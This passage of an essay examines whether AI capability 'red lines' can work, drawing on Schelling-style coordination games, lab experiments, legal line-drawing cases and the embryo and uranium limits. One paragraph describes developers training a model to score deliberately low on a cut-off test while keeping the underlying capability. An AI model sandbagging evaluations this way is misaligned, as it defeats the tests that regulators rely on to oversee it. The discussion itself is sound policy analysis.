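| **A chooses 50** | 6, 2 | 10, 10 | 2, 6 |
| **A chooses 60** | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 10, 10 |

Suppose both are at 50. If one developer moves alone to 60, its payoff drops from 10 to 6, and if it moves alone to 40, its payoff drops to 2, so neither wants to move. The same is true at 40 and at 60. Game theorists call an outcome from which nobody gains by moving alone a Nash equilibrium. This game has three Nash equilibria in which each developer makes a definite choice. All three have the same payoffs, so the payoffs don't help the developers choose among them.

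If both developers choose at random, they match in three of the nine combinations and get 10 each. In the other six, one gets 6 and the other 2, an average of 4. Each developer's overall average is therefore (3 × 10 + 6 × 4) ÷ 9 = 6. Suppose a respected scientist names 50 in a speech that both developers attend. This makes 50 conspicuous, so they can both choose it every time and get 10 each. The speech raises each developer's average by 4, although 50 is no better than 40 or 60.

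The game also gives common knowledge a price. Suppose that A thinks B will choose either 50 or 60, and call the probability of 50 q. Then:

- choosing 50 earns A an average of 10q + 2(1 − q)
- choosing 60 earns A an average of 6q + 10(1 − q)

The stricter limit is better only if q is more than two-thirds. A can be fairly sure that B has heard about 50 and still go to 60, because B may have the same doubts about A. A developer with no idea what its rival will do should also choose 60, which earns an average of 7.3 against a random opponent, compared with 6 for 50 and 4.7 for 40. Doubt therefore makes both more likely to choose the loosest limit, even though they would do just as well if both chose the strictest.

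### When cheating pays

In the example so far, neither developer has a reason to break a limit once both have adopted it, just as no driver gains by driving on the wrong side of the road. Limits on AI are probably harder to maintain, because a developer that promises to respect a limit and secretly exceeds it might get both a more capable product and credit for restraint.

Now suppose a developer that cheats gets 12 in that round. Each does better by cheating when the other keeps its promise, so a conspicuous line is no longer enough. If the two will never deal with each other again, each should cheat.

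The line can hold if the developers interact repeatedly and a breach lowers the cheater's later payoffs. The other side has a probability p of detecting cheating in the round when it happens. If it does, the agreement collapses and both developers get 4 a round from then on. How much a developer cares about those later payoffs depends on its discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A developer with δ = 0.9 values 10 next round as much as 9 now, while one with a low δ cares mostly about the present.

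Cheating once gains 12 − 10 = 2 immediately. If the other side detects it, the cheat loses 10 − 4 = 6 in every later round. The value today of those losses is 6δ + 6δ² + 6δ³ and so on, which adds up to 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the gain is no bigger than the expected loss:

2 ≤ p × 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 − 2δ ≤ 6pδ. Moving the terms with δ to one side and dividing by 2 gives 1 ≤ δ(1 + 3p), and so:

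δ ≥ 1/(1 + 3p)

A developer that plans to cheat in every round faces the same choice each time, so the condition covers that plan too. If detection is certain (p = 1), a discount factor of 0.25 is enough, so even a fairly impatient developer will comply. The required factor rises to 0.4 if the other side catches half of all breaches, about 0.77 if it catches one in ten, and about 0.97 if it catches one in a hundred.

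A conspicuous line is still useful in this version of the game because both sides can use it to recognize cheating. Without it, they would argue about whether each suspected breach counted as one. Schelling thought that the difficulty of replacing a line also deterred breaches. In a limited war, both sides may respect a rule because they can't be sure of finding another in time if it breaks.

Mistaken accusations make cooperation harder. Suppose that in each round there is a chance f that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, and that this also ends the agreement. Cheating now raises the chance of collapse only from f to p. The agreement is also worth less, because it may collapse even if nobody cheats. The condition becomes 2 ≤ δ(p − f) × 6/(1 − δ + δf), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + 3p − 4f). With p at 0.1, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required discount factor from 0.77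 to 0.91. At 7.5% or more, no developer is patient enough. A vague or noisy line can therefore fail even between two developers who both want to keep it.

Cooperation is probably harder to sustain than the arithmetic suggests. Its collapse hurts the developer that was cheated as well as the cheat, so both have a reason to forgive and start again, and a cheat who expects forgiveness has less to fear. The model also assumes that there will always be another round. A developer that thinks one secret breach could win the race outright has little reason to care what happens afterwards, so its δ is close to zero.

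### What people do in the laboratory

Schelling called his own sample unscientific. Economists later ran controlled versions of his puzzles to test whether people who match are reasoning about each other or just happen to like the same things. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) gave two groups the same questions, asking one group simply to pick an answer and the other to try to match a partner. The people trying to match agreed with each other much more often, and on some questions they settled on a different answer. When asked for a number, people who were just picking most often said 7, while those trying to match most often said 1.

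Experimenters now usually report the chance that two players drawn at random choose the same option. If 90% of players choose one of two options, the chance is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If players have no clue which of the two to choose, it is 50%.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) used this measure in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* to test whether focal points survive a conflict of interest. They asked people in Chicago to imagine playing a game with a stranger. Both players would win money if they named the same skyscraper, and the choices were the Sears Tower, the city's most famous, and one other. When matching on either building would pay each player $100, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower. The researchers then raised one player's payoff to $101 for matching on the Sears Tower and the other player's to $101 for matching on the other building. Only 60% of 99 people chose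 the Sears Tower. This brings the chance of a match down to about 52%, so the one-dollar difference removed nearly all the benefit of having a famous landmark.

The skyscraper payoffs were imaginary, so Crawford and colleagues also ran games for small sums of real money in which players chose between the labels X and Y. When a match paid each player $5, 76% chose X. When a match paid one player $5 and the other $6, with the label deciding who got more, 33% of one group and 61% of the other chose X, and the chance of a match fell below the 50% that coin-tossing would give. In one game, a payoff difference of only 2% also pushed the chance of a match below that level.

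People might take more care if more money was at stake. *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) tested this with 288 students at a British university. Each student put one of two slips of paper, marked A and B, in an envelope, and a pair earned money if their slips matched. Each student played only once. The researchers raised the sums from 50 pence to as much as £15, and in some games one partner got 20% more than the other.

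The same calculation works for Schelling's heads-or-tails counts, and they belong in the same table. In every row, people choosing at random would match half the time.

| Experiment | Chance of a match, equal payoffs | Chance of a match, unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling, heads or tails | 75% | 58% |
| Crawford and colleagues, skyscrapers | 82% | about 52% |
| Crawford and colleagues, X or Y | 64% | 46% |
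| Parravano and Poulsen, about 50 pence | 75% | 50% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, about £5 | 72% | 50% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, about £15 | 96% | 50% |

Larger sums did much to help partners coordinate when their interests were identical, but made no difference when they weren't. The stakes of a catastrophe are far higher than £15, but the result is a reason not to assume that rivals will coordinate on AI simply because so much is at risk. Schelling reported that players in his unequal games did much better than chance, though his counts for heads or tails show a fairly modest advantage.

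Researchers disagree about why small inequalities in payoffs disrupt coordination so much. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people reason only a step or two ahead. They first imagine a naive opponent who goes for the bigger payoff, and they use labels only to break ties. Others consider this account too extreme. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that unequal payoffs make people think as individuals instead of asking what the pair should do. Unequal payoffs may also make people stop noticing the labels or doubt that their partner will act on them.

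These games offered only two options, so their results may understate how useful focal points are. In one of Schelling's unequal games, three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order. The player whose letter came first got the most and the one whose letter came last got the least. With six possible orders, three people choosing at random would match less than 3% of the time. But 33 of 40 players wrote ABC, including most of those whom that order put at a disadvantage. At that rate, a group of three would match more than half the time. A test scored from 0 to 100 has far more than six possible cut-offs, so two governments choosing separately would almost never pick the same one without a clue. Even a weak focal point could therefore help them a lot.

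All these players were strangers who met once and couldn't talk, because the experimenters wanted to exclude reputation and learning. But governments can negotiate and compensate whoever loses from a particular line. Better relations between the rivals might help less than one would expect. *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant* (Gächter, Starmer and colleagues, 2021) found that whether closeness between players improved their coordination depended on the game.

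Unequal stakes are a serious problem for AI limits because developers rarely have equally capable models. A limit of 50% on some test would barely affect a company whose best model scores 30%, but it would severely restrict one whose next model will score 55%. If the limit is 60%, the leader can accept it, but the follower may suspect that the leader chose it.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

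In these games the players needed only to agree with each other. An AI limit also has to keep people away from a real danger, and nobody may know where that danger starts. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem through experiments modelled on climate change. They put people into groups of ten and asked them to give up money towards a group total. If the total fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group suffered a large loss. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 units, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200.

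Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, but cooperation collapsed in groups that knew only the range it fell within. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm than uncertainty about where the threshold was.

Simplified figures, again invented for illustration, show why. Ten players have each agreed to give 15 tokens at a cost of 40 cents each, for a total of 150, and each will lose €15 if the group falls short of the threshold. If the threshold is known to be 150, a player who drops out saves €6 but is certain to lose €15, so giving is the better choice. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, dropping out still saves €6 but raises the chance of the loss by only 15 percentage points, which costs the player €2.25 on average, so every player is tempted to drop out. Yet the group would do best to give 200 tokens, because each token costs 40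 cents and reduces the chance of a €15 loss by one percentage point for all ten players, which is worth €1.50 to them together.

In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided danger when the range was narrower than a certain width, but almost always ended up in danger when it was wider. The invented figures also have such a threshold. If the range is w units wide, a player's last token is worth €15 ÷ w to that player, which exceeds its cost of 40 cents only when w is below 37.5. A group facing a range of 145 to 155 can therefore sustain cooperation at 155, but a group facing 100 to 200 cannot sustain it at any point.

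In these experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg fixed the threshold at which harm occurred, and a group that fell short suffered automatically. People who agree on a red line, by contrast, choose where to put it, so it can be arbitrary and still work, provided that everyone knows where it is and the parties' stakes are not too unequal. But crossing an agreed line doesn't automatically bring a penalty. The groups that didn't know the threshold could propose a target and make pledges before they gave any money, but they still fell short because missing the target slightly had no definite consequence.

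Researchers can't say at what test score a model's help with a weapon becomes catastrophic, and their estimates vary widely. A developer that goes slightly past an agreed cut-off therefore has no reason to expect disaster as a direct result. It will stay below the cut-off only if it expects its rivals to notice and respond, and wording such as "substantially" makes it easier to deny having crossed it.

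## Is every cut-off on a capability scale arbitrary, and does that matter?

Critics who call a cut-off arbitrary may mean that the exact point could have been slightly different, that nothing in the world changes at that point, or that nobody can say where that point is.

A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is arbitrary in that 69 would have worked about as well, and driving does not suddenly become more dangerous at 70. Few people consider the limit useless, though, because drivers can easily check whether they are obeying it. A law requiring a "reasonable" speed would avoid the arbitrary number, but drivers would have to guess what a judge might later consider reasonable. A ban on AI giving "substantial" help with weapons would likewise leave developers guessing what counts as substantial.

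The most serious complaint about a red line is that nobody can state it, because then nobody can apply it. The other two complaints leave a usable rule, and how much they matter depends on how harm grows with capability.

### An exchange about the Global Call

*Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* collects Segerie's short posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. In a 2025 comment there, the user habryka objected to the Global Call. Habryka defined a red line as a clear, identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action by regulators, and argued that the campaign's examples contained almost none.

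On autonomous replication, habryka wrote that models keep getting better at the relevant tests, and saw no natural stopping point on the scale. The red line on weapons had arguably been crossed already, because current models give would-be weapon makers slightly more than zero help. If the UN Secretary-General really wanted AI never to lower the barriers to prohibited weapons, habryka asked, did he want to ban all AI development immediately? habryka also made up three mock red lines, against AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population, AI that communicates inaccurate things, and AI that takes water from communities short of it. All three are terrible policies with no clear trigger, and habryka couldn't see what distinguished them from the examples on the campaign's website.

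Segerie accepted that lines on AI behaviour have a troublesome grey area, but he argued that if no natural threshold exists, people should coordinate to create one. Otherwise, he said, AI might pass human ability so gradually that nobody ever finds a moment to object. He compared the problem to nuclear power and aviation, where he said the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year for a given plant or aircraft. "You could have added a zero or removed one. I don't care," he wrote, because what mattered to him was having a threshold.

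This is a good reply to the complaint that the limit could have been set elsewhere. It also partly answers the complaint that nothing changes at the limit, because a publicly agreed limit can serve as a focal point even without a natural break there. But habryka's main complaint was that the campaign had not said what its limits were, and the nuclear example tends to support that complaint. An engineer can compare a reactor's estimated risk with 1 in 10,000, whereas none of the eight examples habryka quoted from the campaign's website sets a numerical limit or names a test.

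Segerie's example has two other weaknesses. First, adding or removing a zero changes the risk a lot. Imagine 100 reactors that run for 50 years, each exactly at the limit. At 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%. At 1 in 1,000 it is over 99%, and at 1 in 100,000 it is about 5%. A government could reasonably care a great deal which limit it signed. Second, the nuclear limit applies directly to the probability of the harm, while a capability red line applies to a test score that stands in for the danger, and someone still has to show that the score tracks the danger.

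Segerie came closer to meeting the main complaint when he offered more precise wording, including an example from OpenAI's safety framework. The framework counts a model as critical for self-improvement if, among other signs, it produces a generational improvement in AI models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. People can dispute why the figure is a fifth and not a quarter, but they know what to measure. This is a capability threshold, like OpenAI's promise on cyberattacks, though a red line could use the same definition. Segerie also suggested that a treaty could leave such details to a technical body, which would update them as the science changed. In 2026, after OpenAI's hacking incidents, he wrote that it was time to write the red lines more clearly, so the campaign had evidently still not settled the matter.

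The weapons objection is different because "never lowers the barriers" isn't arbitrary. It puts the cut-off at zero help, the most conspicuous point on the scale, and in Schelling's terms it resembles "no gas". But the armies that kept to "no gas" on the battlefield had not yet used gas there, whereas current AI models already give some help, if habryka is right about them. Enforcing the line would then mean withdrawing products that hundreds of millions of people use. Negotiators who want a workable limit would have to choose a higher point on the scale, where the points are much harder to tell apart.

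### Why a point can stand when its neighbours would do as well

Judges have long dealt with this problem, since many laws depend on a number. In 1928 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman*, a case about a Kentucky tax on recording mortgages. The tax was 20 cents per $100 on loans that ran for five years or more, and shorter loans were exempt. On a $10,000 loan, a borrower with 60 months to repay owed $20, and one with 59 months owed nothing.

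The majority struck the tax down. Oliver Wendell Holmes, one of four dissenters, accepted that such a line "seems arbitrary" on its own and might nearly as well be a little to one side. But the law distinguishes night from day and childhood from maturity, and it has to mark the change somewhere. Logic and mathematics cannot fix the exact point, so Holmes thought judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". A few odd results near the line would not make the law bad if it was right for most cases.

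Louis Brandeis, who also dissented, listed similar lines that the Court had upheld, including an inspection law that covered mines with six workers but not five, a fire-inspection law that covered hotels with 50 rooms but not 49, and a licensing rule for physicians that depended on whether they had treated 12 people or 11 in the past year.

Holmes's test suits the complaint that a cut-off could have been slightly different, because critics must show that the chosen point is far from any sensible one. Showing that the next point is just as good isn't enough. A limit of 50% on a hacking test would survive if the sensible range ran from 40% to 60%. Holmes's deference also depends on a legislature having the authority to choose. No legislature has that authority over AI worldwide, so governments have to agree on a cut-off, and each may prefer a different point in the range.

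Philosophers treat the complaint that any cut-off is arbitrary as a kind of slippery-slope argument. In *Which slopes are slippery?*, Williams (1995) distinguished two kinds. People who make a "horrible result" argument object to what lies at the bottom of the slope, as when opponents of embryo research have argued that the permitted period for experiments would lengthen until scientists were experimenting on developed embryos. People who make an "arbitrary result" argument object to the slope itself, because any stopping place on it looks unprincipled.

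According to LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, Williams answers logical slippery slopes by drawing a line. A reason for having a line need not be a reason for putting it at one particular point. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who rejects a cut-off at 50 because 51 is just as good must also reject 51 because 52 is just as good, and will never settle on a cut-off, even though everyone agreed at the start that 0 and 100 call for different treatment.

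LaFollette adds that this doesn't settle whether people will keep to the line. Even if the logic is sound, they may slide past it for psychological, social or political reasons, or because judges let them. A developer that has accepted 50 may ask for 52 next year, correctly pointing out that the difference is negligible, and a government that agrees will find it harder to refuse 54. We have to look at history and institutions to judge how likely this is, and it threatens fixed lines much more than the logical complaint does.

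### When nothing changes at the point

The sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle credited to Eubulides of Miletus and named after the Greek word for heap, is the purest form of the complaint that nothing changes at the cut-off. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying the second premise 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap, which is absurd even though both premises look true.

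The argument against AI cut-offs works the same way. If a model that scores 0 on a weapons test is harmless, and one more point never makes a harmless model dangerous, then a model that scores 100 is harmless too. But if we start with a dangerous model at 100 and take away one point at a time, the same reasoning makes the model at 0 dangerous. Since the argument works equally well in both directions, it shows only that single steps are small, which isn't a reason to leave the scale without a limit.

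Philosophers still disagree about how to resolve the paradox of the heap. Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp boundary between heaps and non-heaps that nobody can discover. Others say that "this is a heap" is neither true nor false for piles in the middle. The dispute hardly matters to a regulator, because on both views more testing won't reveal the exact score at which "dangerous" begins to apply. Someone has to choose a cut-off, just as lawmakers chose an age of adulthood without finding the day on which children mature.

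Placing a red line at the endpoint of a scale may not remove the need for a cut-off. A red line on self-improvement could apply only when AI systems do the research with no human involvement, which is a difference in kind. Companies already use AI to write code and to evaluate and train their models, and Segerie noted in 2026 that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. A company could stay within the limit by keeping one employee to approve whatever the system proposed, and the research might go nearly as fast. To prevent this, a government would have to measure how much the humans contribute and set a cut-off on that measure.

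### When nobody can say what the point is

Legal scholars discuss vague wording in terms of rules and standards. A speed limit of 70 is a rule, and "drive reasonably" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts or regulators give a standard its content afterwards. He separates this from how detailed the law is, since a rule can be very simple and a standard can list a dozen factors for a judge to weigh.

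A regulator that writes a rule has to find out in advance what level of care is appropriate. A standard leaves each company to work that out for itself, and a company that knows more about its own costs than the regulator does can exploit that advantage. A rule that sets a cut-off on a test score will also catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, errors that a judge with all the facts could avoid.

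For most law the choice depends on these costs, but for catastrophes timing matters more. A court that decides after an attack that a model's help was "substantial" may punish the developer, but it can't undo the attack, and a bankrupt developer can't pay. This is a strong reason to define an AI red line before a model is released. The drawback is that someone must write a test for models that don't exist yet, and the rule may be out of date within months.

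Segerie's technical body would combine a standard with a number. The treaty would state the standard, such as no substantial help with biological weapons, and the body would turn it into a number before developers released each new generation of models. This answers the complaint that nobody can say where the limit is, as long as the body publishes the number early enough for developers to plan around it. But it also gives one institution the power to raise the number, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for that.

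### Large consequences from small steps

A law can draw a sharp line without treating cases just on either side of it very differently. Brandeis described an inheritance tax that did treat them very differently, taking 3% of a legacy of $10,000 but 4% of the whole sum if it was larger. An heir who received $10,000 kept $9,700, while one who received $10,001 kept $9,600.96, about $99 less. Other states taxed mortgages more gradually than Kentucky did. South Dakota charged 10 cents per $100 for each year or part of a year of the loan, up to 50 cents, so adding a month never raised the tax by more than 10 cents per $100.

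The law professor Adam Kolber distinguished smooth (gradual) arrangements from bumpy (sudden) ones in a 2014 article, *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*. In a smooth relationship, a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch (Kolber 2016, *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*). He accepts that the law must draw difficult lines but thinks they "need not have such dramatic effects". Someone who barely crosses into criminal conduct could get a sentence that reflects how slight the offence was.

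Kolber's later article, *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2020), argues that smoothing the law makes mistakes about where to draw lines less damaging. In criminal law, a small error in a bumpy rule can keep someone in prison for decades longer than necessary. Yet Eisenberg observes in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* that the law is full of bumpy relationships, even though fairness and proportionality would seem to favour smooth ones.

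Under a strict red line, a tiny increase in capability can take a model from lawful to forbidden. A government could make the rule more gradual by requiring stronger safeguards as capability rises, but the rule would then have a series of thresholds instead of the single conspicuous point on which rivals are supposed to settle. Negotiators therefore have to weigh the benefits of a gradual rule against those of a single line. The more harm a misplaced line would do, the more they should favor a gradual rule.

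### What a misplaced line costs

Invented figures can show how large that cost might be. Suppose a test scores capability, x, from 0 to 100, and a new model is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Without safeguards, a model does harm worth x²/100, which is 1 at a score of 10, 25 at 50 and 100 at 100. Safeguards cost 25 for any model and remove all the harm.

Safeguards are worth having when x²/100 is more than 25, which is when x is above 50. The best place for the line is therefore 50. With the line at some other point t, the models below t do their harm and the models above it each cost 25. Adding these up and averaging over the whole scale gives an average cost of:

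(t³/300 + 25 × (100 − t)) ÷ 100

The average loss is 16.67 with the line at t = 50. If a committee mistakenly puts the line at 55, the average loss rises by 0.13, and at 60 it rises by 0.53. With no line, so that no model has safeguards, it rises by 16.67. A line that is off by ten points therefore still avoids about 97% of the extra loss from having no line.

A slightly misplaced line loses little because harm and the cost of safeguards are nearly equal close to the best line. A model at 52 does harm worth 27.04 and safeguards cost 25, so leaving it without them loses only 2.04. Moving the line further from the best one misclassifies more models and loses more on each added model, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the total loss.

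The same holds for a red line, which forbids the model instead of requiring safeguards. A ban deprives people of the model's benefits, which probably also grow with capability. If a model's benefit is x/2, the best line is again 50, where harm and benefit are both 25. Compared with that line, a ban starting at 55 loses 0.07 on average, one starting at 60 loses 0.28, and no ban loses 10.42.

Under these assumptions, Segerie is right that having a threshold matters much more than its exact position, and the objection that 50 could have been 51 is very weak. Developers would still fight over the number. Because the harm falls mostly on other people, a developer loses nothing with a model at 49 but loses 25 with a model at 51. Two points on the test can therefore matter a great deal to a company while making almost no difference to society.

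### When the result fails

The reassuring result depends on harm rising gradually and on the test measuring it. Suppose harm is 0 below a score of 50 and 100 at 50 and above. This might happen if a weapon is useless until its maker masters one last step. Or suppose the test score is unrelated to harm, so that models at every score do the same average harm as before, 33.33.

The table gives the average loss from each line, compared with the best possible line in the same column.

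| Where the line is | Harm rises gradually | Harm jumps at 50 | Score unrelated to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every model needs safeguards) | 8.33 | 12.50 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.47 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| 45 | 0.12 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 4.17 |
| 55 | 0.13 | 3.75 | 4.58 |
| 60 | 0.53 | 7.50 | 5.00 |
| No line | 16.67 | 37.50 | 8.33 |

A line at 55 loses about 29 times as much if harm jumps as it does if harm rises gradually. A line five points late also loses three times as much as one five points early. The early line imposes an unnecessary safeguard burden of 25, while the late line avoids that burden but allows harm of 100, for a net loss of 75. If harm above the jump were 1,000, the late line would lose 39 times as much as the early one. Having some line matters even more when harm jumps, and so does its position.

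Regulators who suspect that danger jumps at some capability score will rarely know which score. Suppose they think the jump is equally likely to come anywhere from 40 to 60, and that safeguards are justified once there is a 25% chance that a model has passed it. They should then act at a score of 45. If the possible harm were ten times as large, a 2.5% chance would be enough, and they should act at 40.5. So the sensible line is near the bottom of the range, and it gets closer to the bottom as the possible harm grows.

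Such a line is harder to defend in public. A developer whose model scores 46 can truthfully say that the model is probably harmless, since the chance that it has passed the jump is only 30%. Regulators would have to explain that they put the line there because of that 30% chance.

The last column is worse for red lines. If the score is unrelated to harm, a line at 50 requires safeguards for half of all models, but picking those models by coin toss would work just as well. No position between 0 and 100 is better than requiring safeguards for every model. The majority in the Kentucky case objected on similar grounds. They thought the length of a loan might reasonably affect the size of a tax but not whether the borrower should pay one at all, so moving the line from five years to four would not have satisfied them.

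Some critics of AI red lines think today's tests are close to this case. A commenter on *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, a forum post about red lines, argued that acing a benchmark is very far from being dangerous enough to serve as a useful red line. Progress also comes from many small improvements, and models are strong at some tasks but weak at closely related ones. Segerie himself wrote in 2026 that tests of biological risk were saturated, and that the next level would mean making dangerous things in a laboratory. Once every leading model gets nearly full marks, a test can't separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, wherever the cut-off is. A low score is still reassuring, but passing a cut-off near the top of an easy test is weak evidence that a model could cause harm.

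The figures also rest on the assumption that models are spread evenly along the scale. If all the leading models score between 50 and 60, the average loss from a line at 60 rises from 0.53 to 5.33, which is no better than having no line, because no model reaches it. Competition makes such bunching likely, since rival companies tend to release models of similar ability within months of each other.

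The cut-off may also cause models to bunch just below it. A developer can keep its model's score at 49 by making the model less capable, as the rule intends, or by training it to do badly on that particular test without reducing the underlying ability. If enough developers do the latter, the score will stop tracking harm near the cut-off, where the law relies on it. If regulators respond by lowering the cut-off to 45, models that score 44 will soon appear.

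## What happened to arbitrary limits in nuclear, embryo and climate policy?

States also gather just below limits. In his doctoral thesis, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) describes an international crisis as a contest in which one state draws red lines and the other looks for gains it can make without crossing them. The challenger often uses a fait accompli, which Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defines as "imposing a limited gain without permission" and hoping the other side will put up with it. His example is a robber who grabs a wallet and bets that the owner won't attack him to get it back.

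Altman argues that four kinds of red line invite such moves. An arbitrary line has no natural break, so a small step past it looks too minor to punish. Nobody is sure where an imprecise line lies, and an incomplete one leaves open another route to the same goal. If a line is unverifiable, the challenger can cross it in secret or deny having done so.

Altman tested part of this on every seizure of a small piece of territory since 1918 that he could find. Two-thirds of them were in a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. Only one of the 36 island seizures he counts, the Falklands, led to war. The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the world's territory is grey. If a tenth of it is, a grey area was 18 times as likely as a clear one to be the target. If half of it is, a grey area was only twice as likely.

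Altman's data are less alarming about gradual erosion, since they contain only about seven cases in which one state took territory from another piece by piece, as Germany did in the 1930s. But a state has to decide to take each piece, whereas AI companies can move up a capability scale simply by releasing better models.

People who argue about AI red lines usually cite a few famous limits from other fields. These cases show how particular limits came under strain, but they can't show how often limits succeed, because quiet successes and early failures tend to be forgotten.

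### Fourteen days for human embryos

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and scientists could then study human embryos in the laboratory. In 1982 the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. The committee's 1984 report proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation, and that breaking the limit should be a crime.

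The committee accepted that an embryo develops continuously and that no stage is more important than another. But its members thought the public needed a precise decision. They chose as their reference point the primitive streak, a band of cells that appears at about day 15 and marks where the body's axis will form. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so it is hard to regard it as one individual. Some bodies that advised the committee preferred other markers, such as the end of implantation in the womb or the start of the nervous system. Three of the 16 members opposed all embryo research.

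The 14-day limit on embryo research was less arbitrary than a cut-off on a test score because it came just before a visible biological event, though biology can't settle whether that event has any moral importance.

Parliament put the limit into law in 1990. The Act forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and it treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, not counting time spent frozen. An inspector can therefore check the laboratory's records instead of examining the embryo. Warnock later said one merit of the number was that everybody could count to 14. Researchers need a licence from a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and a breach can bring up to ten years in prison.

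Other countries copied the 14-day limit on embryo research. In a 2016 *Nature* article calling for a review of the rule, Hyun, Wilkerson and Johnston counted at least 12 countries with the limit in law, and others had it in scientific guidelines. Switzerland chose a stricter limit of seven days, and Germany banned creating embryos for research.

For most of this time the rule barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive in a dish for much longer than a week. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 to 13 days, and both ended their experiments to respect the limit.

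Pressure to change the 14-day limit followed quickly. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of forbidden activities without proposing a new limit. It called for public discussion in each country and said specialist reviewers could consider individual projects where the law and public opinion allowed. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the British regulator also backed 28 days in November 2024. Neither body can change the law, which in Britain only Parliament can do.

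The reason for both proposals was that scientists know very little about the third and fourth weeks of development, whereas they can study later stages in tissue donated after abortions. Opponents of embryo research can still say that they predicted this slide, as in the "horrible result" argument that Williams described. The record only partly supports them. The scientists' society dropped its limit within five years of anyone coming near it, but by then British law had kept the same limit for three decades.

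The 14-day rule is also incomplete in Altman's sense. Researchers can now grow structures that resemble embryos from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 a group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew one that looked much like a 14-day embryo. Most lawmakers wrote their rules before such structures existed, so it is often unclear whether the limit applies. Australia's regulator decided in 2021 that one early type of these structures counts as an embryo. A scientist elsewhere might be able to study something very like a 15-day embryo without breaking any law.

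### Twenty per cent for uranium

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238, usually in centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, classifies uranium as low-enriched below 20% and highly enriched at 20% or above. Weapons-grade uranium is typically above 90%.

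On an ordinary ruler, 20 is less than a quarter of the way to 90. Counting atoms gives a different picture.

| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 |
| 3.67% (fuel for many power stations) | 26 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 60% | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.1 |

A country that has enriched uranium to 20% has removed about 136 of every 140 atoms of uranium-238. Enrichment work isn't strictly proportional to the atoms removed, but experts usually estimate that about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade is done by then. Treating 20% as an early stage therefore badly underestimates how close a country is to a bomb.

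According to Brown and Glaser's *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, the 20% limit was already in use in 1955, when the United States began supplying research reactors abroad and promised its partners small amounts of uranium enriched to no more than 20%. In the 1960s the United States exceeded its own limit, exporting fuel enriched to around 90% because reactors ran better on it. From 1978 it paid to convert those reactors back to fuel below 20%.

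A uranium bomb becomes steadily heavier and less practical as enrichment falls, with no abrupt change at 20%. The smallest bare sphere of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction weighs roughly 50 kg at weapons grade, about 185 kg at 45% enrichment and nearly 800 kg just under 20%. A limit of 18% or 22% would therefore have made much the same distinction.

The argument for staying near 20% was better than the argument for choosing exactly 20%. Highly enriched fresh fuel is easier to turn into a bomb. But fuel at very low enrichment contains more uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium in the reactor, and plutonium can also be used in bombs. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, weighed both dangers at a range of enrichment levels when he reviewed the reasons for setting research-reactor fuel at just under 20%.

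Inspectors can check the line well by weighing containers, taking samples, measuring the proportions of the two forms of uranium in a mass spectrometer, and wiping surfaces for stray particles that show what a plant has really made. The line also determines how closely they look. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) discusses an article which says that the agency's first safeguards glossary, in 1980, classed uranium at 20% or more as "direct-use" material. The agency aims to detect the diversion of fresh direct-use material within a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

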